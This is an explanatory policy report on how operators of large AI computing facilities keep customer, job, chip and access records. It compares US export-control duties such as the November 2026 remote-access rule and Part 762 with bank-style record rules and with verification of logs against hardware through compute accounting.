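# Record retention and tamper-evident logging duties for operators of large AI computing facilities

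## Records a computing facility produces and the duties in force in late 2026

A large AI computing facility is a data center, or a group of linked data centers, full of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The company that runs the facility is the operator. Some operators use the machines themselves, some rent them out, and some do both. Renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software is called infrastructure as a service. Governments care about these facilities because anyone with enough accelerators can train a powerful model, and a visitor looking at the racks cannot tell whose model it is. One proposal is for governments to license the largest facilities and, as a condition of the license, require operators to keep records of customers, jobs, chips and access in a form that inspectors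 can trust.

Clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators need more power and cooling than a single data center can supply, so Google, Cisco and Marvell are turning to networks that join data centers across regions (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). A single job may then run in two distant data centers, and its records may be created in both.

A customer may be an AI company, a university, or another cloud company that rents the machines out to its own customers. A single rental can involve several countries. Nscale, a British operator, supplied more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips at a data center in Norway to Spring (SG), a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Spring brought in 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale's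 filings for a US share offering did not mention ByteDance directly.

### Records that arise in ordinary business

An operator would produce most of these records even if no law required them, because it needs to know who used what to bill its customers. The customer file holds the evidence of who a customer is, who owns it and how the operator checked. It usually starts with a contract, a company registration and payment details, and ownership is often the least documented part. In the Norwegian case, the name on the contract points to Singapore, and only the ownership records show the link to China.

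Job records come from the scheduler, the software that assigns accelerators to the accounts that request them. The accelerator inventory lists each chip by serial number, with its rack and the dates it arrived, went for repair or was permanently removed. Operators want this list for warranties and insurance anyway. Access logs include a physical log, produced by badge readers and visitor books, and an administrative log, which shows which employees signed in to the control systems and what they changed. The administrative log deserves more attention than it tends to get, because an administrator with enough privileges can edit all the other records.

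Billing records list what a customer was charged for usage. They are useful as evidence because the customer also holds a copy and has a reason to dispute errors, but this protects only against overcharging. A customer and an operator who both want to hide a job can agree on a false invoice.

The job record is the least familiar of these. The example entry below is invented, and the names and number of fields vary between real schedulers.

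| Field | Sample entry | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 0048127 | Place in the log; a gap in the numbers suggests a missing entry |
| Account | AC-20931 | The account that asked for the machines |
| Customer file | CF-7714 | Where to find the customer's identity and ownership |
| Site | Site B, Hall 3 | Where the machines stand |
| Accelerators | 1,024 Nvidia H100s, with serial numbers | Which chips did the work |
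| Start | October 5, 2026, 08:00 UTC | When the customer got the chips |
| End | October 19, 2026, 08:00 UTC | When the customer gave them back |
| Accelerator-hours | 344,064 | 1,024 chips for 336 hours; the basis of the bill |
| Declared purpose | Training a language model | What the customer said the job was for |
| Written | October 19, 2026, 08:00:04 UTC, by scheduler | When the entry came into being, and from what source |

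Nearly all of this comes from the operator's own systems, but the customer supplied the declared purpose, and the operator may have no means of checking it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second, so 1,024 of them could have performed at most about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in two weeks (a FLOP is one floating-point operation, and the total measures the size of a training run). The entry does not show how much of that capacity the customer used. It is usage metadata, which records facts about use but none of the content (the prompts, outputs, training data, code or model weights) that passed through the machines.

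Debates about record duties often conflate four questions: what the operator records, how long it keeps the records, whether later changes can be detected, and who may read them. The sample entry includes a purpose but no code, and a government could ask for more or less. The retention period could be a month or a decade, counted from the end of the job or from the day the customer closes the account. A log is tamper-evident if an inspector can detect that someone has altered it, for example by changing 1,024 to 124, even if nothing prevents the change. Keeping a log for longer does not make it tamper-evident. Access is a separate matter too, since an operator could keep flawless records for twenty years without showing them to anyone.

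### The licensing regime that does not yet exist

Government licensing of AI facilities, with conditions about records, is largely hypothetical. US export licenses cover shipments and transfers of chips, not the operation of AI data centers, and there is no well-known example of an operating license elsewhere. Most of the record conditions people discuss are therefore proposals, or analogies with other industries such as banking, rather than duties in force.

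The closest scheme to a facility license is a US one from 2024. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, offered to approve particular data centers abroad in advance, so that exporters could ship chips to them without a separate license each time. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country would also have to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure", and that approval might require detailed information about the operator's customers and safeguards. The approval is something like a facility license because it belongs to a place and depends on how the operator behaves. But its purpose is to make buying chips easier, and an operator can choose to go without it and have its suppliers apply for ordinary licenses.

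### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Export control law now bears most directly on operators' records. For years, it had a gap that let a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip rent the same chip in a third country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

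Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the gap. It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect at once, on November 19, 2026, while the public can still comment until January 19, 2027. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as bringing controls on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

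The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. An operator that bought its chips for other customers also needs a license once it starts to serve a Chinese company above the threshold.

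"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's rating in these units is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that in January 2025 the White House equated 26.9 million units with roughly 1,700 advanced chips. That is about 15,800 units a chip, the rating of an H100. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, a small number next to a cluster of 100,000, and fewer newer chips would reach it because each counts for more. The invented job in the table, at about 16 million units, would exceed the threshold by itself if its customer had a Chinese parent. The Norwegian rental would exceed it easily. Even if each B200 counted for no more than the older H100, 2,000 of them would total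 more than 31 million units.

How to add up the units is less clear. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to one data center or across "linked data centers", facilities that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping computing for customers from the listed countries separate from their other computing. It also identifies the method of aggregation as a subject for public comment. The rule's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", so it is somewhat unclear whether an operator must add three mid-sized Chinese customers together. And because the unit measures speed, two jobs of 500 H100s each appear to exceed the threshold only if they overlap. To prove whether they did, an operator would need the start and end times in its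 job records.

The declared purpose may also matter legally. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Chips that ByteDance uses to rank TikTok videos would presumably be exempt, but the same chips would not be if they were training a general language model, so an operator who relies on the exemption needs some evidence of what the customer was doing.

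As for the customer file, Bureau of Industry and Security tells data centers, foreign chip foundries and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, and to cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed places. Much of this was already expected practice. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), written by another law firm nine months before the rule, goes through guidance from May 2025 in which the bureau listed warning signs. One is a customer who will not disclose where its parent company has its headquarters. Another is a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its own users have their headquarters outside China. The same guidance recommended extra scrutiny for data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register went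 further for chips sold to China itself, and made it a licensing condition that the recipient apply "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. (A know-your-customer rule is a duty to identify customers, verify their identity and keep the evidence. Commerce has also proposed one for cloud providers generally.)

In export law, "knowledge" covers reason to know and awareness of a high probability, as well as actual knowledge. Morgan Lewis point to a July 2025 settlement in which an exporter paid $140 million for violations under that standard. The firm warns that boilerplate clauses and a customer's signed statement will not outweigh other signs of a violation. Although the rule's summary does not include this point, it follows that an operator needs a record of what it checked and when. Without one, it will struggle to show that it had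 no reason to know of a violation.

Operators who were already serving such customers above the threshold before the rule's publication have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. Those who continue without one "face future export restrictions", which seems to mean that their supply of new chips could be restricted. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so this part may be disputed.

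The November rule also formally rescinds the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration in January 2025, would have set up a worldwide, tiered system of chip licenses and the first controls on the weights of certain closed AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the federal code for another year and a half. The AI Diffusion Rule's security and reporting conditions are no longer current law. A few pieces survive, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of US claims over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

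### What export law says about keeping records

As of August 2026, *Part 762* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations requires anyone who takes part in a covered transaction to keep the contracts, correspondence, notes, financial records and other papers that pertain to it. They must generally keep these records for five years from the latest of the export, any known reexport, transfer or diversion, or any other termination of the transaction. If a chip left the United States in March 2024 and its owner knowingly transferred it within Norway in December 2026, the records must be kept until December 2031. Once an agency has asked for a record, even informally, nobody may destroy it without that agency's written permission, regardless of its age.

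Part 762 covers records that a company has "made or obtained", and its general duty does not require an operator to create a job log. If an operator's scheduler deletes entries before anyone thinks of them as export records, the operator may have little to preserve. It is also uncertain how many job records the chapter covers. A job for a customer with a Chinese parent now bears on whether a transfer of chips needed a license. The record of that job therefore very likely pertains to a covered transaction, while the record of a job for a Norwegian university probably does not. The general list of records includes serial numbers of certain exported firearms but has no equivalent for accelerators.

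The text is unexpectedly strict about alteration, but only for reproductions. A company that keeps reproductions instead of originals must use a system that preserves the first image and records every change, including who made it and when. It must store this information so that nobody can alter it afterwards, which goes beyond tamper-evidence to prevention. A company that keeps an original only has to keep it in the form in which it received or created it, and a job log that began as a computer file is an original. The drafters had paper in mind (the system must capture both sides of the page), and they placed the safeguard at copying, when a paper record was most at risk, whereas a digital log is at risk all the time.

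Bureau officials, and others the bureau designates, may inspect and copy the records free of charge. Inside the United States, they begin with a request and can follow it with a subpoena and a court order. People abroad who fall under the duty must also produce records on request, though they are harder to compel. A company that stores records as digital images must be able to find everything about a transaction by party, country or document number. It does not have to make the records searchable by chip or by hour, as an inspector of a computing facility would want.

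The November rule lists Part 762 among the parts it amends, but neither its summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes includes a new recordkeeping duty. The amendment probably just updates cross-references. In August the chapter still referred to records under three license exceptions, AIA, ACM and LPP. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* traces all three to the AI Diffusion Rule. Only ACM, the manufacturing exception, clearly outlasted that rule, so the amendment most likely removed the references to the other two. Nothing suggests a change to the five-year retention period.

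There are three competing views on what a licensing government should add to these requirements. The first is to copy the rules for banks, which list the records to keep, set how many years to keep them and entitle an inspector to see them. The second is to rely only on records that an inspector can check against the machines, because an operator can keep a false log that looks as orderly as a true one. The third is to have operators keep as little as possible, because any stored record can leak or be used for a purpose nobody foresaw when the law was passed.

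## The case for bank-style record duties

Banks see their customers' payments, but the government mostly does not, so since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 the United States has required banks to keep records, report some of what they notice, and let examiners check both. Supporters of a similar duty for compute operators think operators are in much the same position. Only a few companies can supply enough accelerators to train a leading AI model, and they know who rented the machines and for how long. An outside agency would learn almost none of this. If a dangerous model turns up a year later, the training job will be long finished and the machines will be in use for something else, so an investigator will be able to find out who trained it only if someone kept a record.

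A private company in this position is called a regulatory intermediary. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on compute providers, cites banks as the precedent and points out that cloud companies already have some duties of this kind, such as reporting child sexual abuse material. The Bank Secrecy Act also covers businesses other than banks. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2026) lists casinos, insurers and dealers in precious metals among the businesses that need a compliance program, and Congress added stablecoin issuers in 2025. Extending such duties to another industry would therefore have precedent, although these businesses all handle money or valuables, unlike compute operators.

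### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made the first full case for applying the bank model to compute providers. At the time, no rule required US cloud companies to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. Egan and Heim did not want to ban rentals to Chinese customers, because a ban could push those customers toward other suppliers. They also saw an advantage in renting chips rather than exporting them, because an operator can switch off a rented chip at any time, while nobody can recall an exported one.

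The scheme would apply to customers whose total computing, measured in FLOP, exceeds a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models in 2023, so that only a handful of projects would qualify. An operator can calculate the total from the type of chip and the chip-hours billed, without looking at the customer's code or data. The operator would know of most large customers in advance, since an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team. For the others, the operator would track the total, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the identity checks.

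A threshold of this kind depends on old records. Suppose a government set it at 10^25 FLOP. The invented job in the sample entry, 1,024 H100s for two weeks, could have used at most about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A customer who ran that job repeatedly at full speed would trigger the first warning during the fifth job and reach the threshold during the ninth, about four months after starting. An operator that deleted its job records after 90 days and kept no running total would never detect this. The November 2026 export rule avoids this problem because its threshold is based on computing speed. The count is also rough. Egan and Heim note that trial runs and revisions may bring a developer's total to two to four times what the training itself required.

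For each customer above the threshold, the operator would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, governing documents and directors' names. For key personnel and every beneficial owner (a person who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it), it would also collect date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. It would check all this against government registries. It would also ask for a general description of what the computing was for and, if the customer was a reseller, look into who was renting from it. Egan and Heim expect customers to have most of this information ready, because their banks already ask for it.

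The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and operators would have to report customers who matched them. Some of the suggested criteria are easy to apply, such as being on the Entity List, the US government's list of organizations subject to special export restrictions. Others take judgment, such as strong links to a country of concern or an unclear source of funding. A request for far more computing than the leading models normally need would also count. Operators would keep monitoring customers after the first check, in case their usage stopped matching the stated purpose.

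Finally, the operator would keep records of the above-threshold computing it had provided and of the requests it had refused. Records of refusals could be useful because a company that one operator turns away may well try another. In their list of requirements, Egan and Heim give no retention period and say little about the form of the records. They think companies that train models on their own machines might usefully keep the same records, but that the government would probably need new legal authority to require it.

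The Commerce Department adopted part of the idea in a January 2024 proposal to require identity checks and two-year record retention for cloud companies in general. GZERO Media's *Banking rules are coming to AI* described the plan as applying bank rules to a new industry.

### The bank rules step by step

The bank rules are much more specific. They appear in several sections of title 31 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, and are easiest to follow in the order a bank encounters them.

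Section 1020.220, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth before opening an account. Within a reasonable time after opening it, the bank must verify enough of this information to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It must also check the customer against designated government lists of known or suspected terrorists. The bank must record the identifying information, a description of any document it relied on, the methods and results of any other checks, and how it resolved discrepancies. It must keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes, and the other records for five years after making them.

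Section 1020.410, eCFR's *Records to be made and retained by banks*, covers funds transfers of $3,000 or more. The sender's bank must record the sender's name and address, the amount, the date, any instructions and the identity of the recipient's bank. It must also record the recipient's name, address and account number if it receives them with the order. Any intermediary bank and the recipient's bank must keep the payment order too, so one transfer leaves records at two or more institutions. If the sender is not an established customer, the bank must also record identification details. Banks can choose how to store these records, but must be able to retrieve them by the customer's name and, for established customers with an account for such transfers, by account number. This retrieval system suits an investigator who already has a suspect, but would be less useful to one who had an AI model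 and wanted to know which machines had trained it.

The general rule is section 1010.430, eCFR's *Nature of records and retention period* (2010). It requires banks to keep required records for five years, presumably from the making of the record where no other section names a starting point. Banks must also store records so that they are accessible "within a reasonable period of time", allowing for the type of record and its age. A bank may rely on records it makes in ordinary business, but if it makes none of a transaction that the rules cover, it has to write one. The export rules in Part 762 have no general duty to create missing records, so a bank-style rule would close an important gap for computing.

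Banks must also report some events. When a customer deals in more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank generally has 15 days to report it and must keep a copy of the report for five years (section 1010.306, eCFR's *Filing of reports*). Suspicious-activity reports involve more judgment. Section 1020.320, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers actual or attempted transactions of at least $5,000. The bank must report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the transaction is designed to evade the rules, or that the transaction makes no sense for this customer and has no reasonable explanation. It has 30 days from first noticing the facts, or up to 60 if it has no suspect. It must not tell the customer that the report exists, and the law protects it from being sued for reporting. It must keep the report and the supporting documents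 for five years from filing.

Some of these periods can end while the customer still has an account. Suppose a company opens an account in March 2027 and the bank verifies its identity the same day. The company makes a large transfer in June 2028, the bank files a suspicious-activity report about something else in October 2029, and the account closes in March 2034. The bank may discard its notes on the identity check in March 2032, two years before the account closes. It may discard the transfer record in June 2033 and the report in October 2034, but it must keep the customer's name and address until March 2039. A compute operator under the same rule could lawfully destroy the evidence of its ownership checks while the customer was still renting its chips, even though it might need that evidence in an export case.

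### Why records need reports and examiners

A bank can recognize that a payment is unusual for a customer only if it still has the customer's earlier payments to compare it with. When the bank reports the payment, it alerts the government to one case among millions, and the supporting documents give investigators evidence to work from. The law treats these documents as filed with the report, but the bank keeps them and provides them when FinCEN, the police or an examiner asks. Examiners also search the bank's records for transactions that it should have reported and did not. Without records, they could not distinguish a bank with nothing to report from one that had failed to report.

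The early history of the Bank Secrecy Act shows that written duties achieve little without enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply across the industry. Regulators also punish obstruction. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a $50 million settlement in July 2026 between New York's financial regulator and Swedbank, which had withheld information from an investigation. The penalty covered the bank's lack of candor but not the underlying conduct.

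Banks have had examiners for decades, but rented computing has no comparable body. A government that copied only the text of the record rules might get something like the years from 1972 to 1985. Egan and Heim saw this problem, so they asked for a new unit in the Commerce Department, suggested spot checks, and urged regulators to impose serious penalties for deliberate violations. They also suggested paying employees who report violations, which seems especially apt here because an employee may be the only person outside the deal who knows that a job is missing from the log.

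### Where the mapping holds and where it fails

The table pairs each bank record with its nearest equivalent in a computing facility. The right-hand columns are an analogy, and no law imposes them on operators.

| Bank record | How long the bank keeps it | Compute counterpart | How well it maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address and identification number | Five years after the account closes | Customer file | Well for direct customers; a reseller's own users may not appear |
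| Notes on how the bank checked them | Five years after the bank makes them | Notes on identity and ownership checks | Well, including the flaw that they can expire before the customer leaves |
| Record of a transfer of $3,000 or more | Five years | Job record | Poorly on purpose: a payment has an amount and two parties, while a job has a purpose that its metadata may not show |
| Payment order at the recipient's bank | Five years | None, except the customer's copy of the bill | Fails: no second regulated company records the job |
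| Report of more than $10,000 in cash in a day | Five years from the report | Notice that a customer has passed a FLOP threshold | Partly: FLOP add up over months and across operators |
| Suspicious-activity report and its documents | Five years from filing | Report on a high-risk customer, with the files behind it | Partly: operators have little experience of what a suspicious job looks like |
| None required when one person moves money within one bank | Not applicable | An operator's in-house job | Badly: the same exemption would leave out companies that train on their own machines |

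The most serious problem is that job records don't show what the computing was for. If $40,000 went to a sanctioned company, the amount and the two names are most of what an investigator needs. The sample job record shows that 1,024 chips worked for one account for two weeks. Where the offense depends on who the customer is, as it largely does under the November export rule, that record and a sound customer file are about as useful as a bank's. They are much less useful where the offense depends on what the customer did, such as training a model without a required safety review. Egan and Heim concede that operators will find it hard to verify a customer's stated purpose, because training a model and running a finished one can both take enormous amounts of computing, and some cloud services are deliberately built so that the operator can't see what customers are running. Egan and Heim would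 instead judge from the number of chips, how the operator has connected them and how long they run, which may separate training from other uses but will not show what a model is for.

A defender of the bank model could reply that banks do not see purposes either. A $40,000 transfer looks the same whether it pays for machine parts or for drugs. The bank has to judge whether the transfer fits the customer, and it can also ask the customer about it. Morrison Foerster reports that in September 2026 FinCEN and four banking regulators confirmed that a bank may inquire about the purpose of a transaction without breaching the secrecy of its reports. An operator could likewise ask its customers what a job is for. This is a good reply, but the comparison is limited because a training job has no recipient, while a payment has one whom an investigator can question and whose bank has its own record of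 the order.

Hidden ownership has become harder to deal with since 2023. Egan and Heim had hoped that shell companies would become less useful once a new US rule, due to start in January 2024, required companies to report their owners to FinCEN. But in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted domestic companies. Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, reported that this eliminated a database banks had hoped would help them check their customers. Some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their non-American owners, but a Delaware company with a Chinese parent does not have to. An operator renting to that company would have to rely heavily on what the company chose to disclose, even though the November rule now makes the parent's location decisive.

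An AI developer could try to evade these duties by splitting a project between accounts or operators. When banks began to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers similarly split large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. Splitting would probably be less practical for a developer than for a money launderer, because developers want their chips in one tightly connected cluster. Egan and Heim also propose that operators compare customers, perhaps using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names their lists share without revealing the others. Antitrust law may limit such cooperation.

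Egan and Heim's scheme is weaker on customer identification than the bank rules it copies. A bank identifies every account holder, however small the account, whereas an operator would make its full checks only on customers near the threshold. Ten small accounts with the same hidden owner might never attract attention. Egan and Heim do suggest adding a lighter identity check for all cloud customers, and the case for copying banks looks considerably stronger with it.

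### Changes to the bank rules in 2026

The bank model is under revision. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to "fundamentally reform" the compliance programs of banks and other financial institutions. The proposal's statement of scope refers to the program rules (section 1020.210 for banks), which require internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer and staff training. Neither that statement nor FinCEN's summary of the main changes mentions recordkeeping, so the retention periods above appear unaffected.

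FinCEN does not appear to have finalized the proposal. Comments closed on June 9, and the Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule for its own banks in July. In September, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) was still advising banks on how to prepare for a final rule, and in late October Morrison Foerster described the rules as proposed.

The larger effect would be on examination. Once a bank had properly set up its program, regulators could bring certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank ran it. The Federal Reserve's version would focus on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, and a few missing records might well count as technical. Supporters of bank-style duties for computing would therefore need to decide whether to copy the newer version or the older one, which is stricter about details. That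 strictness matters if the missing record is for a job that somebody wanted to hide.

A separate FinCEN proposal, from November 17, would make permanent an existing exemption for banks, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Under the exemption, a bank need not collect a company's ownership information again each time the company opens another account. The firm welcomes this as a saving with little loss. The same exemption would suit an operator whose customers open a new account for every project, though the operator would then need another way to notice a change of owner. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, and the proposal would not change other Bank Secrecy Act requirements.

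FinCEN has also decided against some new record duties. In October FinCEN (2026) withdrew a plan for records, identity checks and reports on certain cryptocurrency transactions, citing the administration's deregulatory agenda. In November, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026), FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a 2020 plan to lower the $3,000 threshold to $250 for transfers into or out of the country. Some commenters had wanted the threshold raised instead, because it dates from 1995 and inflation means it now covers payments worth less in real terms.

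A FLOP threshold would become outdated much faster. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review theirs regularly, and cited estimates that the computing used in training was doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, the largest training runs would have grown 8 to 64 times in three years, and a threshold left at GPT-4's level would now cover many more developers than the handful they intended.

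## The case for records checked against the machines

When money moves between two banks, each bank keeps its own record of the transfer. A company that trains a model on its own machines has no such second party. It owns the chips, runs the job, writes the log entry and pays the penalty if the entry shows a violation. If it logs a training run as "customer chatbot", or logs nothing, no outside record contradicts it.

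Some researchers conclude that a government should trust an operator's log only as far as an inspector can check it against something the operator can't easily fake, such as the number of chips in the building or the electricity they draw. Most of this work is about treaties, where the operator might be a rival government, which affects how much proof the researchers ask for.

### Wrong entries and missing entries

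*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says an inspector has to establish both that records are correct, meaning the jobs in them happened as described, and that they are complete, meaning no job is missing. A log that records a training run as chatbot use is incorrect. A log that omits the run is incomplete, even if every other entry is true.

An inspector can test whether log entries are correct by checking a random sample, for instance by re-running part of each job on trusted machines. Sampling can't reveal missing entries, because it draws only from entries that exist. Numbering the entries helps a little, and an append-only log makes deletions hard to hide, but neither reveals a job that was never logged. To test whether the log is complete, the inspector needs to compare its total with one from another source.

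A correctly described job may still break the rules, so someone has to examine the job itself as well as its label. A job may also be missing from the log because the machines it ran on are missing from the inventory, which studying the log won't reveal. Baker and colleagues expect a cheat to exploit the weakest check, so they judge a whole scheme by that check. They also point out that an operator could mislabel part of a forbidden run and leave out the rest, staying under the limits on both mislabeling and omission. They suggest setting each of these limits at about half the overall limit.

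*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, identifies incompleteness as the main limitation of the usage metadata that cloud companies already collect. Each company has data only on its own customers, nobody combines the data, and none of it covers companies that use their own machines.

### What three proposals ask operators to keep

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that the chips themselves should produce some of the evidence. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would hash the piece of the model in the chip's memory and save the hash where the operator could not change it. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in a harmless model just beforehand. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask the operator to explain each one.

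To answer an inspector, the operator would need the saved copies and a "training transcript", made up of the training data in order, the settings, and versions of the model saved during training. Each version can take up terabytes, and the operator would have to store them until the inspection. It would need transcripts for small runs as well as large ones, because a fragment from one chip doesn't show how big the run was.

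This is a heavy storage duty, but it would let inspectors inspect only a small number of chips. Shavit considered an operator with 100,000 chips, each saving a copy every ten days on average, and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP. If a run reached twice the limit, inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching it within 30 days of its end. Shavit intended the proposal for domestic regulation as well as treaties, and cited financial record-keeping rules as a precedent. The proposal left open the large problem of how to detect a forged transcript reliably.

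Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, relied more on the operator's own records. They proposed that each data center keep a registry of what its chips were doing, with transcripts detailed enough for someone else to repeat a training run. They thought operators could start such a registry within a year. Because it would contain some of a company's most valuable secrets, they suggested keeping it encrypted except inside a data center that both sides trust.

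Baker and colleagues ask for the most material. Operators would declare which large clusters they own and how they used them. The declarations would include model weights, code, training data, and the prompts and outputs of models in use. The duty would apply only to computing on the scale of thousands of chips running for months. Because prompts may contain medical or classified information, the paper suggests storing some of the material for "perhaps days", especially if inspectors find no discrepancies. A bank keeps much less information about each transaction, but for five years.

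Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check these declarations. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power draw. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work, none of which depends on the operator's records being reliable.

### Compute accounting

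The most direct way to test whether records are complete is compute accounting. An inspector works out how much computing a facility could have done, subtracts the declared jobs and the downtime, and asks about the remainder. The example below uses an invented facility with 100,000 accelerators over a 30-day month.

| Item | Accelerator-hours | Share | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 72.0 million | 100% | 100,000 accelerators × 24 hours × 30 days |
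| Declared jobs | 64.8 million | 90% | Job records |
| Maintenance and idle time | 3.6 million | 5% | Repair records and the scheduler |
| Unexplained | 3.6 million | 5% | What remains |

The unexplained hours are equivalent to 5,000 accelerators working all month on something that nobody wrote down. If each matches an H100's 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the hidden work could amount to:

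3.6 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. One month's unexplained computing is about half of that, so two months' worth would be enough to train a model above the threshold. US thresholds have been higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and California used the same figure in its 2025 law on frontier models. With a 5 percent gap, it would take more than 19 months to accumulate that much unexplained computing.

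Accounting for 95 percent of a facility's time is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, at least for a facility this large. With 1,000 accelerators, the unexplained 5 percent would take 16 years to reach the EU threshold. A government would do better to set the tolerance in FLOP than as a percentage. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP of unexplained computing a month, the operator in the example would have to account for about 99 percent of its hours.

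The idle hours are also the operator's own claim. If a hidden job had used all the hours listed as maintenance and idle time, the gap would double and the hidden work could pass 10^25 FLOP in one month. Power readings would help detect this, because an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one.

The pattern of missing hours also matters. If 5,000 connected machines have no entries for a month, an inspector should suspect a training run. The same number of hours scattered in ten-minute gaps between jobs would be far harder to use for training, and may just reflect crashes and restarts. A monthly total would be the same in both cases, so the job records need start and end times and machine serial numbers.

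The hardest figure to check is the 64.8 million hours of declared jobs. An operator could perform a real job efficiently, claim that it took longer, and use the difference for something else. One method that Baker and colleagues outline starts instead from the number of operations the declared job required, which an inspector can calculate from the model and data:

Hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

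Utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job and the hardware. Baker and colleagues would have the inspector assume a high figure, so that an unusually efficient cheat gains nothing, and they mention that about 50 percent is common in training. Suppose the operator in the example is honest and its jobs ran at 40 percent. If the inspector assumes 50 percent, the declared operations account for only 51.8 million hours, and another 13 million become unexplained. The honest operator now appears to be hiding 23 percent of its hours for the month. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on what similar jobs achieve in practice, and perhaps helping operators to reach it, but they expect significant error to remain.

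Scher and Thiergart identify a related problem. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector would then need to know whether the extra work was repetition or a second job.

### Are the tools ready?

Most methods for checking records against the machines aren't ready to use, and supporters of this approach say so. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. Baker and colleagues think operators could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe add-on processors that could prove a model took less than a given amount of computing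 without revealing the exact figure, but these too have unsolved technical problems.

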